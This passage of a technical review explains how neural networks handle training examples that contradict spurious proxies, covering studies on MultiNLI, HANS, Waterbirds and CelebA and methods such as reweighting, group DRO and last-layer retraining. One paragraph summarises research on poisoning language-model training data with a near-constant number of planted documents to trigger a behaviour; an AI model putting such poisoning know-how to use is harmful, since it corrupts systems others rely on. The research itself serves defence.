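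Web data is noisier. Udandarao and colleagues found no shared concept between image and caption in 5% of LAION-400M pairs and 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Not all of these captions are wrong, since a caption can describe something the search didn't cover. But if a proxy fails once in a thousand cases, even the 5% rate could produce many more false contradictions than real ones.

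Labeling errors can also hide real exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that some groups in real datasets may have noisier labels than others. If hurried annotators glance at the trees and label 30% of the gulls in forests as landbirds, those photographs are no longer counted as exceptions and instead support the background rule.

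## Whether models learn from the contradicting examples or memorise them

A network can get a contradicting example right in training either by changing its general rule or by memorising the exception. Both give the same training accuracy, so researchers tell them apart by testing the network on new examples where the proxy fails. They have found clear cases of both. Which one happens seems to depend mostly on how well the network can already detect the features that the goal depends on.

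### Taking the exceptions away

Tu and colleagues tested whether language models use the exceptions to the word-overlap rules in MultiNLI and QQP. They had counted 727 exceptions in MultiNLI and 247 in QQP. They took BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, and trained them further on each dataset (fine-tuning). For comparison, they also trained a BERT network from random weights. They then evaluated the models on two difficult tests: HANS, which has 30,000 sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on word overlap, and PAWS, which has 677 pairs of questions that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

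| Model | Pretraining text | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | none | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

All the pretrained models scored above the 50% expected from guessing on HANS, but the network without pretraining did not. On PAWS, pretraining made no consistent difference, and every model scored below 50%.

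The models may have learned from ordinary text that word order matters, which would explain the HANS results without the exceptions in MultiNLI. To test this, Tu and colleagues took the training pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first and removed those with the most word overlap first. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. With 6.4% of the training set removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than networks without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples didn't lower accuracy.

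Removing the exceptions changed the models' answers to new sentences. This would not have happened if the models had only memorised them, so the exceptions must have affected the general rule. But the removed 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 examples, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so most of the removed pairs contradicted the overlap rule only partially. The experiment shows that the models learned from this wider class of examples, but not that the 727 would have been enough.

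### Harder patterns and longer training

Tu and colleagues suggest that the exceptions in QQP did not help because the pattern in PAWS is harder to learn. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar. Two PAWS questions may differ only in whether something is classy for the poor and trashy for the rich, or the other way round.

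They also fine-tuned the models directly on 11,990 examples from each test. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose only slowly towards 90%. QQP has just 247 exceptions among its 364,000 question pairs, and 11,990 is nearly 50 times that number, so the exceptions in QQP were probably too few. It is still unclear how many would be enough, because the models in this experiment saw only PAWS examples.

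The length of training also mattered. Researchers usually fine-tune such models for three or four epochs, or passes through the data. Earlier work had reported 53.8% accuracy on HANS for BERT-base, while Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs and got 62.5%. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Stopping training when the ordinary validation score levelled off would have missed much of this improvement.

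During those later epochs, the model's accuracy also rose on high-overlap exceptions in MultiNLI's validation set, which it had never trained on, so it was not just memorising more exceptions. Training on related datasets at the same time improved the results further, and Tu and colleagues attribute most of that gain to better generalisation from the same few exceptions.

### How easily a network can extract the goal

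The difference between HANS and PAWS suggests that the number of exceptions a network needs depends on how hard the goal is for that network. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* by varying the share of contradicting examples from zero to 50%.

The researchers began with sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was always whether the sequence contained a 2, and the goal was one of four rules of varying difficulty. Before they added any contradictions, each of the 200,000 training sequences satisfied both the proxy and the goal, or neither. They then replaced some of these with sequences that contained a 2 but didn't satisfy the goal.

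The network made no errors when it only had to detect a 1, once 200 training sequences (0.1% of the set) contradicted the proxy. But when it had to check whether the first and last numbers were equal, it kept relying on the 2 as a proxy even when a large share of the sequences contradicted it.

Lovering and colleagues used prequential coding, as Marty and colleagues did for digits and colours, to measure how easily the network could extract each feature. Detecting a 1 took about 290 bits, slightly fewer than detecting a 2. Comparing the first and last numbers took about 398,000 bits. A list of 200,000 yes-or-no labels needs only 200,000 bits, so by this measure memorising every label would take fewer bits than learning the rule. The description-length calculation therefore predicts the failure, although the 398,000-bit estimate is probably too high because networks overfit the small batches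 used early in the coding.

The pattern was similar for language models that judged whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, the goal was to check that the verb agreed with its subject, and the proxy was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" contradicts the proxy, because "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical. For each of 20 such pairs of goal and proxy, the researchers measured the smallest share of contradicting examples each model needed to perform almost perfectly. This share was smaller when the goal was easier to extract relative to the proxy, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the goal was easier to extract than the proxy, the models learned it without any contradicting examples.

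Lovering and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and they did not change how extractable a feature was to see whether behaviour changed too. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned with rewards instead of labels and reports a similar bias.

### What pretraining changes

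Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, came closer to a causal test by varying the amount of pretraining. They pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks that paired a grammatical goal with a superficial proxy. For example, the goal might be to detect whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the proxy whether the sentence contains "the".

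In each task, the proxy was either perfect or failed in 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples. The table shows where the models began to favour the goal, with each percentage converted to a number of examples in a training set of 10,000.

| Words of pretraining | Contradicting examples needed in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
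| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| about 30 billion | roughly evenly split with none |

These figures combine all 20 tasks, but the results varied a good deal between tasks. In one, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 contradicting examples to adopt a rule about verb forms instead of one about capital letters, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models tended strongly to rely on capitalisation but made little use of sentence length.

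Most of the models could learn the grammatical features when there was no proxy, including many that preferred the proxy when both were available. So the later stages of pretraining mainly changed which features the models preferred. The additional pretraining text came from a different distribution than the fine-tuning tasks, and it made each contradicting example in those tasks more effective without changing how many there were.

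The contradiction rates here are similar to those of the word-overlap rules in MultiNLI and QQP, but the sentences come from templates and the goals are simple grammatical features. Warstadt and colleagues expect tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, which also require knowledge of the world, to take more data.

### When 70% is still not enough

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa tested much higher shares of contradicting examples. They trained BERT-base to answer questions about short passages, using 4,000 or 5,000 training examples, and varied the share that contradicted a given proxy from zero to 100%. They looked for the share at which the model did equally well on questions where the proxy worked and questions where it failed.

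This happened when 70% of the training examples contradicted the proxy of choosing an answer from the first sentence. For two proxies in multiple-choice questions, it took 80% and 90%. For two others, including choosing an answer from the sentence most similar to the question, the model did better on examples where the proxy worked, at almost every share of contradicting examples. Shinoda and colleagues also found that proxies that were easier to learn needed fewer contradicting examples, which seems to conflict with Lovering and colleagues' results.

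The two studies may conflict because they used different tests of success. Lovering and colleagues tested whether the model got nearly every answer right, in tasks where the goal determined every label. Equal accuracy on questions where the proxy works and questions where it fails is a poor test of whether a model has dropped the proxy, because the first kind may be easier. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by measuring how much people's accuracy differs between the two kinds.

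A model that learns a new proxy can also score equally on questions where the original proxy works and questions where it fails. For example, if 70% of the answers lie outside the first sentence, the model may learn to avoid that sentence. When Shinoda and colleagues raised the share of contradicting examples past the point where the scores were equal, scores fell on questions where the original proxy worked, as we would expect if the models had learned a new proxy. So we shouldn't read their percentages as the contradiction rate a model needs to learn the goal.

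Testing a model on a different dataset is also not enough to tell whether it learned from the contradicting examples or memorised them. Mikula and colleagues found that methods that reduced reliance on a known proxy often lowered accuracy on other question-answering datasets, while some models that relied on it more did better on those datasets. The datasets share many proxies, so a higher score on a new dataset can mean that the model has learned a shared proxy more thoroughly.

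### Counts and shares

In all these experiments the training set stayed about the same size, so the number of contradicting examples and their share of the data rose together. Collecting more data from the same distribution raises the number but leaves the share about the same.

In the description-length calculation, whether the share matters depends on how well the goal fits the labels. If the goal takes D extra bits and each exception costs c, the number of contradicting examples at the crossing point is

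εn* = (D/c) × ε/(ε − δ).

If the goal fits every label, δ is zero and the learner needs D/c contradicting examples, or 50 with the earlier values, however rare they are. If δ is above zero, the number needed also depends on ε, the share of contradicting examples. With ε at 0.1% and δ at 0.09%, the learner needs 500 contradicting examples. If ε falls to 0.09%, no number is enough.

Security research provides some evidence that, in large language models, the number of training examples of a given kind can matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) hid harmful documents in training data, as an attacker might. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A roughly constant number of harmful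 documents had the same effect on all the models, although these documents made up a much smaller share of the larger datasets. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

So a few unusual examples can still affect a model trained on a large dataset, but it's less clear that they would change a general rule. The documents in this study changed the models' behaviour only in one distinctive situation that the rest of the data didn't cover, which is closer to storing an exception than to replacing a proxy. Anthropic, which took part in the research, also notes that the behaviours were simple and that the pattern may not hold for more complex ones or for larger models.

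### Why memorising can be cheaper

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simple model in which the share of contradicting examples does matter, and the learner tends to memorise those examples.

Let y be the label, say +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let a be the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. In most training examples a equals y. The learner doesn't see either directly. Instead, each example has three kinds of feature:

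- a core feature, equal to y plus random error with variance σ²_core;
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus random error with variance σ²_spu;
- N noise features, which have nothing to do with the bird or the background and differ from one example to the next, like the specks of dust on a photograph.

The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total is its answer. When there are many more noise features than examples, countless settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues show that training favours the one with the smallest weights. More exactly, it approaches the direction of the solution that minimises

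‖w‖², subject to y_i (w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where w is the list of weights, x_i is the list of features of example i, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

The noise features make memorising possible because there are so many of them that the noise patterns of any two examples are almost unrelated. The classifier can therefore adjust its weights to match one example's pattern, which changes the answer for that example and hardly affects any other. For each memorised example, shifting its total by k adds about k²/v to ‖w‖², where v is the sum of the example's squared noise features.

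Now compare a classifier that uses only the spurious feature with one that uses only the core feature. If the spurious feature is almost free of error, the first needs to memorise only the examples in which the background is misleading. If the core feature has a lot of error, the other must memorise many ordinary examples too, because the bird is hard to make out in them. With n examples in total, of which n_min contradict the proxy, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some spurious-only solution satisfies

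‖w‖² ≤ A + B n_min / v,

while every core-only solution satisfies

‖w‖² ≥ C n / v,

where A, B and C are positive constants. When n_min is small enough compared with n, the spurious-only solution has smaller weights, so training prefers it.

The main theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features. It assumes that at least 100 examples contradict the proxy, that these make up at most one example in 2,001, and that σ²_core is at least 1, along with limits on σ²_spu and v. Under these conditions, a classifier with enough noise features is wrong on at least two-thirds of new examples from its worst group, which is worse than guessing. A classifier with no noise features cannot memorise, and its worst-group error is below one quarter in a similar setting where the groups are weighted equally and the number of examples is unlimited.

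### More data at fixed proportions

Sagawa and colleagues' result concerns the size of the model, but their bounds also suggest that, in this setting, more data from the same distribution need not reverse the preference for the proxy. If the dataset doubles and the proportions stay the same, n and n_min both double. The lower bound for the core feature then doubles, and the upper bound for the spurious feature at most doubles, because A doesn't change. So if the bounds favoured the spurious feature before, they still do.

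For example, when σ²_core is 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of cases. If one in 2,001 examples contradicts the proxy, then in a million examples the spurious feature is misleading in about 500 and the core feature in about 159,000. In ten million, the numbers are about 5,000 and 1.59 million. The learner has ten times as many contradicting examples, but to use the core feature it would also have to memorise ten times as many errors.

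This is an inference from the bounds, so it holds only where the theorem's conditions do. Most of these conditions get no harder to meet as the dataset grows. The number of contradicting examples rises above 100 and stays there, and the limit on v, which is n_maj/360,000 for n_maj ordinary examples, becomes looser. But the limit on σ²_spu, which is 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), falls slightly, from about 0.0037 with 200,000 ordinary examples to 0.0026 with 200 million, so the spurious feature has to be a little more precise.

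The theorem's most important condition is on model size. The number of noise features must exceed an unspecified threshold, and the argument behind the theorem requires far more noise features than examples. If the dataset grows but the model doesn't, the model eventually can't memorise all the exceptions, and the theorem no longer applies. Developers usually enlarge models and datasets together, so real systems may or may not pass that point.

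The other important condition is that the core feature contains errors. If it always equalled the label, a weight of 1 on it would fit every example, and the norm of that solution would not grow with the dataset. The norm of the spurious-only solution would still grow with n_min, so enough data from the same distribution would favour the goal. In the crossing formula, errors in the core feature act like the goal misfit rate δ, even if every label is correct.

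### Wider networks

The theory grew out of an unexpected result with image classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, using a loss that gave each group the same total weight. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training photographs in its worst group and 25.6% of the new ones. The largest networks classified every training photograph correctly but misclassified over 60% of new photographs from the worst group. Average accuracy improved with width, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a wide network.

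Waterbirds showed a similar pattern. The best model got 26.6% of new images in its worst group wrong, while models large enough to fit the whole training set got at least 42.4% wrong. In both datasets, the large models did worst on the smallest group, even though they had fitted its training examples perfectly.

Using a smaller network is not enough on its own, since worst-group error was high at every network size with ordinary training. A small network can't memorise the exceptions, but it can still get them wrong if they contribute little to the average loss.

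To help identify the cause, the researchers simulated 3,000 examples, 10% of which contradicted the proxy, and made the core features much noisier than the spurious ones. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models. Larger models did better instead of worse when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise, made them less precise than the core features, or balanced the groups. Balancing had the same effect on the real images, where the researchers discarded most of the ordinary examples to do it.

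The simulations support the idea that a model tends to learn whichever solution leaves it less to memorise. But they all used 3,000 examples, so they don't test whether more data in the same proportions would change which solution the model learns.

### Reconciling the results

The MultiNLI and image results fit together if a network's ability to learn from exceptions depends on how well it can already detect what determines the goal. Tu and colleagues' comparison of BERT with and without pretraining is the best evidence for this. Both networks had the same architecture and trained on the same sentences, including the exceptions. Only the pretrained one did better than chance on HANS, so the other gained nothing from the exceptions.

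Marty and colleagues offer an explanation based on description length. Pretraining has already stored some of the data's structure in the network's weights, so the goal takes fewer additional bits to learn. This makes D smaller in the crossing formula, so fewer exceptions are enough. Pretraining may also make the core feature less noisy, in which case the network has fewer ordinary examples to memorise when it uses the goal. The results of Warstadt and colleagues are consistent with both effects.

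But pretraining helps only if it makes the right features clear. The Waterbirds models in the 2020 experiments used features from a pretrained image network, and the larger ones still memorised the birds on unusual backgrounds. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) took two networks, one trained on Waterbirds and the other CLIP, and looked for the pairs of Waterbirds images that each represents most similarly. In the examples they show from both networks, the paired images had similar backgrounds but often very different birds. A network that represents images this way can recognise the background more easily than the bird.

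Fazla and Hashemi also analysed the order in which a network learns. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and let α be the share of training examples in which the background matches the label. In a simplified model of a neural network, they prove that the proxy dominates early training if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

For Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the proxy has a head start if the background is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. During the head start, the network's loss is low on ordinary examples and high on contradicting ones. More data from the same distribution wouldn't remove the head start, because the condition depends on the share of contradicting examples and not on their number.

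Once the loss on ordinary examples is low, most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions, and the network can reduce it either by learning the goal or by memorising the exceptions. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, the later epochs improved accuracy on new exceptions, so the models were learning the goal. In the large image networks, training error on the exceptions fell to zero without a similar improvement on new images. Training settings can also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that networks rely less on spurious features when training updates the weights in larger steps.

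A smaller training set with a better mix of examples can be more useful than a larger one. Fazla and Hashemi gave each Waterbirds image separate scores for how hard its bird and its background were to learn, without using the group labels, and used the scores to select 10% of the training set. Ordinary training on this 10% improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% compared with training on the full set, even though the discarded images came from the same distribution as the rest.

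Marty and colleagues' digit experiments give the most direct evidence on dataset size. More data at fixed proportions moved the networks from using colour to using shape. The networks started from random weights, so pretraining is not essential if the goal is learnable and fits the labels.

In another version, the digit's shape predicted the label less reliably than a small watermark did. The watermarks came from a bank of random patterns, so a network could use them only by memorising which pattern went with which label. With little data, memorising the patterns wasn't worthwhile. Reliance on the digit rose with the size of the dataset, peaked, then fell as the networks switched to the watermarks, so for these networks a medium-sized dataset was better than a small or large one. The switch took more data when the bank of patterns was larger, and less when the digit was less reliable.

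## What giving minority examples more weight shows

Researchers can test whether a network made full use of the examples that contradict the proxy by giving them more weight and retraining on the same data. If accuracy in the worst group rises, those examples contained enough information to learn the goal, and ordinary training (ERM) underused it. This test is impossible with a perfect proxy, because the minority groups contain no examples to reweight.

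If giving minority examples more weight repairs a model, that doesn't show that more data from the same distribution would also have worked. In a thousand of the blurred photographs from the earlier example, 95 labels match only the background and 45 match only the bird's shape, so more data favours the background. If each photograph with an unusual background is counted 19 times, so that usual and unusual backgrounds have the same total weight, the 45 photographs count as 855 and the labels favour the shape by nine to one. The weights add information that the labels lack, because somebody had to decide that the background was the proxy before sorting the photographs into groups.

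### Four ways to rebalance a dataset

The most direct method is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's frequency. Training then minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ_i / p_i,

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and p_i is the share of the training set that belongs to the same group as example i. Every group now has the same total weight. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues got the same effect by drawing training examples from each group with equal probability.

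Equal weights don't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues developed keeps an adjustable weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. For simple models with a convex loss, some fixed set of weights would give the same solution. For neural networks there may be no such set. The paper gives an example with two data points in which one compromise solution has a loss of at most 0.6 on either point, but every weighted average of the two losses is lowest at a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

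Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA.

The remaining method retrains only the network's last layer. An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, freeze the earlier layers, and fit a new last layer to a small set of examples in which all the groups are equally common. They take these examples from the validation data, which the network hasn't trained on.

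Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared three of these methods under the same conditions in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). The table shows worst-group accuracy with ordinary training and with each method, and each comparison comes from a single study.

| Method | Study | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% → 88.0% | 47.8% → 83.3% | 66.4% → 64.8% |
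| Reweighting | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% → 87.6% | 79.7% → 84.3% | 67.6% → 69.6% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% | 66.4% → 77.7% |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% → 87.1% | 79.7% → 86.9% | 67.6% → 78.0% |
| Subsampling | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% → 89.1% | 79.7% → 85.6% | 67.6% → 68.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% | 65.9% → 74.7% |

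On the two image datasets, every method improved on ordinary training. Subsampling improved on it on Waterbirds even though it discarded more than 95% of the images. Idrissi and colleagues advise researchers who care about the worst group to question the mantra "just collect more data".

Ordinary training scored much higher in their study than in the others, probably in part because they tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, then used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose both the model and the point in its training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 17.2 for reweighting and 10.4 for subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Some ordinarily trained networks evidently rely on the proxy much less than others,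 but they can't be identified from average accuracy.

Balancing the groups works less well on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues think that reweighting gave the rarest group too much emphasis and the others too little. Subsampling balances the groups by discarding 96% of all sentence pairs, although only about 7% contain one of the four negation words. Most of the discarded pairs contain none of these words, and the network could have learned from them how sentences relate.

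Rebalancing can also lower average accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Waterbirds, average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, so the error rate tripled. On CelebA the average fell from 95.3% to 91.3%, and on MultiNLI it barely changed. The original Waterbirds network was therefore doing well by the measure it was trained on. It didn't recognise birds perfectly, and the background helped it with birds it might otherwise have got wrong. Training on more images with the same correlation between bird and background would keep rewarding that use of the background until the network could recognise birds well enough that the background no longer helped.

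### Why weights can stop mattering

Reweighting worked in the table, but it failed in the wide CelebA networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2020. The explanation uses the margin of a training example, m = y(w · x), where y is the label (+1 or −1), x is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and larger when it is right and more confident.

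When the margin m is large, the usual loss is close to e^(−m). If an example counts 62 times, its loss becomes 62e^(−m), which is about e^(−(m − 4.1)) because the natural logarithm of 62 is about 4.1. The extra weight therefore has the same effect as reducing that example's margin by about 4.1.

Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can reduce the loss further by scaling up all its weights, which multiplies every margin by the same factor. When the margins are in the thousands, a difference of 4.1 hardly matters, and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss whatever their group. In the limit, training approaches the max-margin classifier, which solves

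maximise over w with ‖w‖ = 1: min over i of y_i (w · x_i).

The group weights don't appear in this formula, so ordinary and reweighted training approach the same solution. In Sagawa and colleagues' theory of memorisation, this solution is the classifier with the smallest weights, and it relies on the proxy under the theory's conditions.

Subsampling changes the solution because it removes examples altogether. In the earlier example of a million cases, the spurious feature was misleading in about 500 and the core feature in about 159,000. Balancing the groups leaves about 1,000 examples. The spurious feature is still misleading in about 500 of them, but the core feature is now misleading in only about 160.

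The experiments are consistent with this account. A large network trained on a subsample of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

But real training runs may stop long before they reach the limit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained last layers for ten times the usual number of steps and found that they still hadn't converged to the max-margin classifier. The theory predicts this slow convergence. Its worst-case bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to log(log t) / log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the bound by only about a third. Hill and colleagues also found that a group's smallest margin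 predicted its accuracy on new examples poorly. The max-margin argument explains why example weights lose influence as training continues, but it can't predict how much influence remains when a particular run ends.

### Stopping before the network fits everything

If a network can fit every training example, group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting, because no group has a high loss for the method to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to prevent a perfect fit: penalizing large weights up to 10,000 times more strongly than usual, and stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new images.

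| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits the data | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Preventing the networks from fitting the training data perfectly made ordinary training worse and group DRO better. A restricted network has to get some training images wrong, and the average loss is lowest if those images belong to small groups. With the strong penalty, the ordinary Waterbirds network correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for the network trained with group DRO. More data with the same proportions wouldn't change this, because the small groups would still contribute the same small share of the average.

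On MultiNLI, the stronger penalty didn't help. Early stopping did, with group DRO reaching 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%.

Models also overfit small groups more, so a low training loss is less reliable evidence of good performance on them. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the researcher chooses. The added term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. Setting C too high improved performance on the smaller groups at the expense of the larger ones.

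Subsampling depends less than reweighting on when training stops. Idrissi and colleagues found this in a simulation with 1,200 noise features, where a model trained with reweighting learned the core feature only if they stopped training at the right time.

### What the last layer ignores

Retraining the last layer can't create new features, so when it repairs worst-group accuracy, the network must already have features that distinguish the classes without the proxy. The original last layer gave these features too little weight relative to the background features.

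Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing Waterbirds networks on pictures of birds against plain grey. A network trained with the usual 95% agreement between bird and background scored 73.8% in its worst group on ordinary test images, but 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained without any examples in which bird and background disagreed, scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained on birds against grey backgrounds scored only slightly higher on the grey images, at 95.5%. The first two networks had learned to recognise birds almost as well as they could, but the background often had more influence on their predictions.

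Those networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned to recognise birds. So the researchers also trained networks from random weights on images that join an easy picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder one. The harder picture determined the label, and the 0 or 1 was the proxy. When the proxy was perfect, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. But a new last layer trained on balanced data still reached high accuracy if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, and worked less well if it was a car or truck. When the proxy was wrong for 1% or 5% of the training images, retraining the last layer brought accuracy close to the best achievable on all three datasets.

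A few examples in the original data that contradict the proxy can therefore help a network form the right features, even when its answers still depend on the proxy. With a perfect proxy, the network may form those features anyway, but the balanced data for retraining has to come from outside the original data.

If ordinary training already learns the right features, group DRO may work mainly by changing how the last layer weights them. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by retraining the last layers of networks trained with each method. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network had scored 68.8% in its worst group and the group DRO network 90.6%. After retraining, they scored 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, the specialised methods beat ordinary training by no more than one or two points after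 retraining.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to do better in the worst group after retraining. This suggests that collecting more data of the same kind could help indirectly, by improving the features without correcting their weights. Retraining on a small balanced set could then correct the weights. However, they compared different networks rather than datasets of different sizes, so they didn't test this directly.

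The balance of the retraining set seems to matter more than whether its images are new. Earlier research had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both sets from 0.05 to 1, and compared retraining with ordinary training on the two sets combined. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, so setting aside data from the same distribution for the last layer is not enough.

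About 600 of the 1,200 Waterbirds validation images show a bird on the unusual background, compared with about 240 such contradicting examples in the training set. Retraining on the validation images therefore adds new evidence as well as changing the weights. The CelebA validation set has roughly the same mix as its training set, so the rise from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA is better evidence that the network had underused what it already had.

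### Features that mix the goal and the proxy

Retraining can fail to remove a proxy if the network has no separate feature for the goal. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for this failure in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training images had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers therefore had to make counterexamples to the rule that a patch means a benign lesion, by adding patches to photographs of malignant lesions.

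| Group | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining improved accuracy on malignant lesions but lowered it on benign ones. It also set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero. Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of a photograph activated the remaining neurons. Some responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion unless there was a patch, in which case they responded to the patch instead. A new last layer can give such a neuron less weight, but it can't change what the neuron responds to.

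The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. After retraining, the network did better on both groups with patches than on either group without them, although a patch in the balanced data should carry no information about the diagnosis. The network may have been able to tell added patches from real ones, which would have been a new proxy learned from the artificial examples. Le and colleagues didn't test this. They warn that their findings may not apply to other datasets and that activation maps can be inaccurate.

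Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit. When an object's texture and shape conflict, networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify it by texture, and they classify it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer therefore removed only a small part of the preference for texture, although it fixed most of the problem in Waterbirds.

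Better pretrained networks seem to need less correction. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA by training ConvNeXt, a stronger image network, in the ordinary way and then retraining its last layer. Most of the other comparisons, like those of Hill and colleagues in 2025, used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Both are much smaller than current language models, so these results are weak evidence about how much current models underuse the exceptions in their training data.

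### Finding contradicting examples without group labels

All four methods require someone to label the proxy as well as the goal, which is expensive for a large dataset and impossible if nobody knows what the proxy is. Several alternatives use the network's mistakes to find the contradicting examples. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, so that it learns mainly the proxy, and then trains a second network on a dataset with many copies of each example the first one got wrong. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on Waterbirds, 75.6% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI, no better than well-tuned ordinary training.

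The method can fail because the first network learns some of the exceptions too. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, try to prevent this by changing the loss on example i to

ℓ(f(x_i) + λb_i, y_i),

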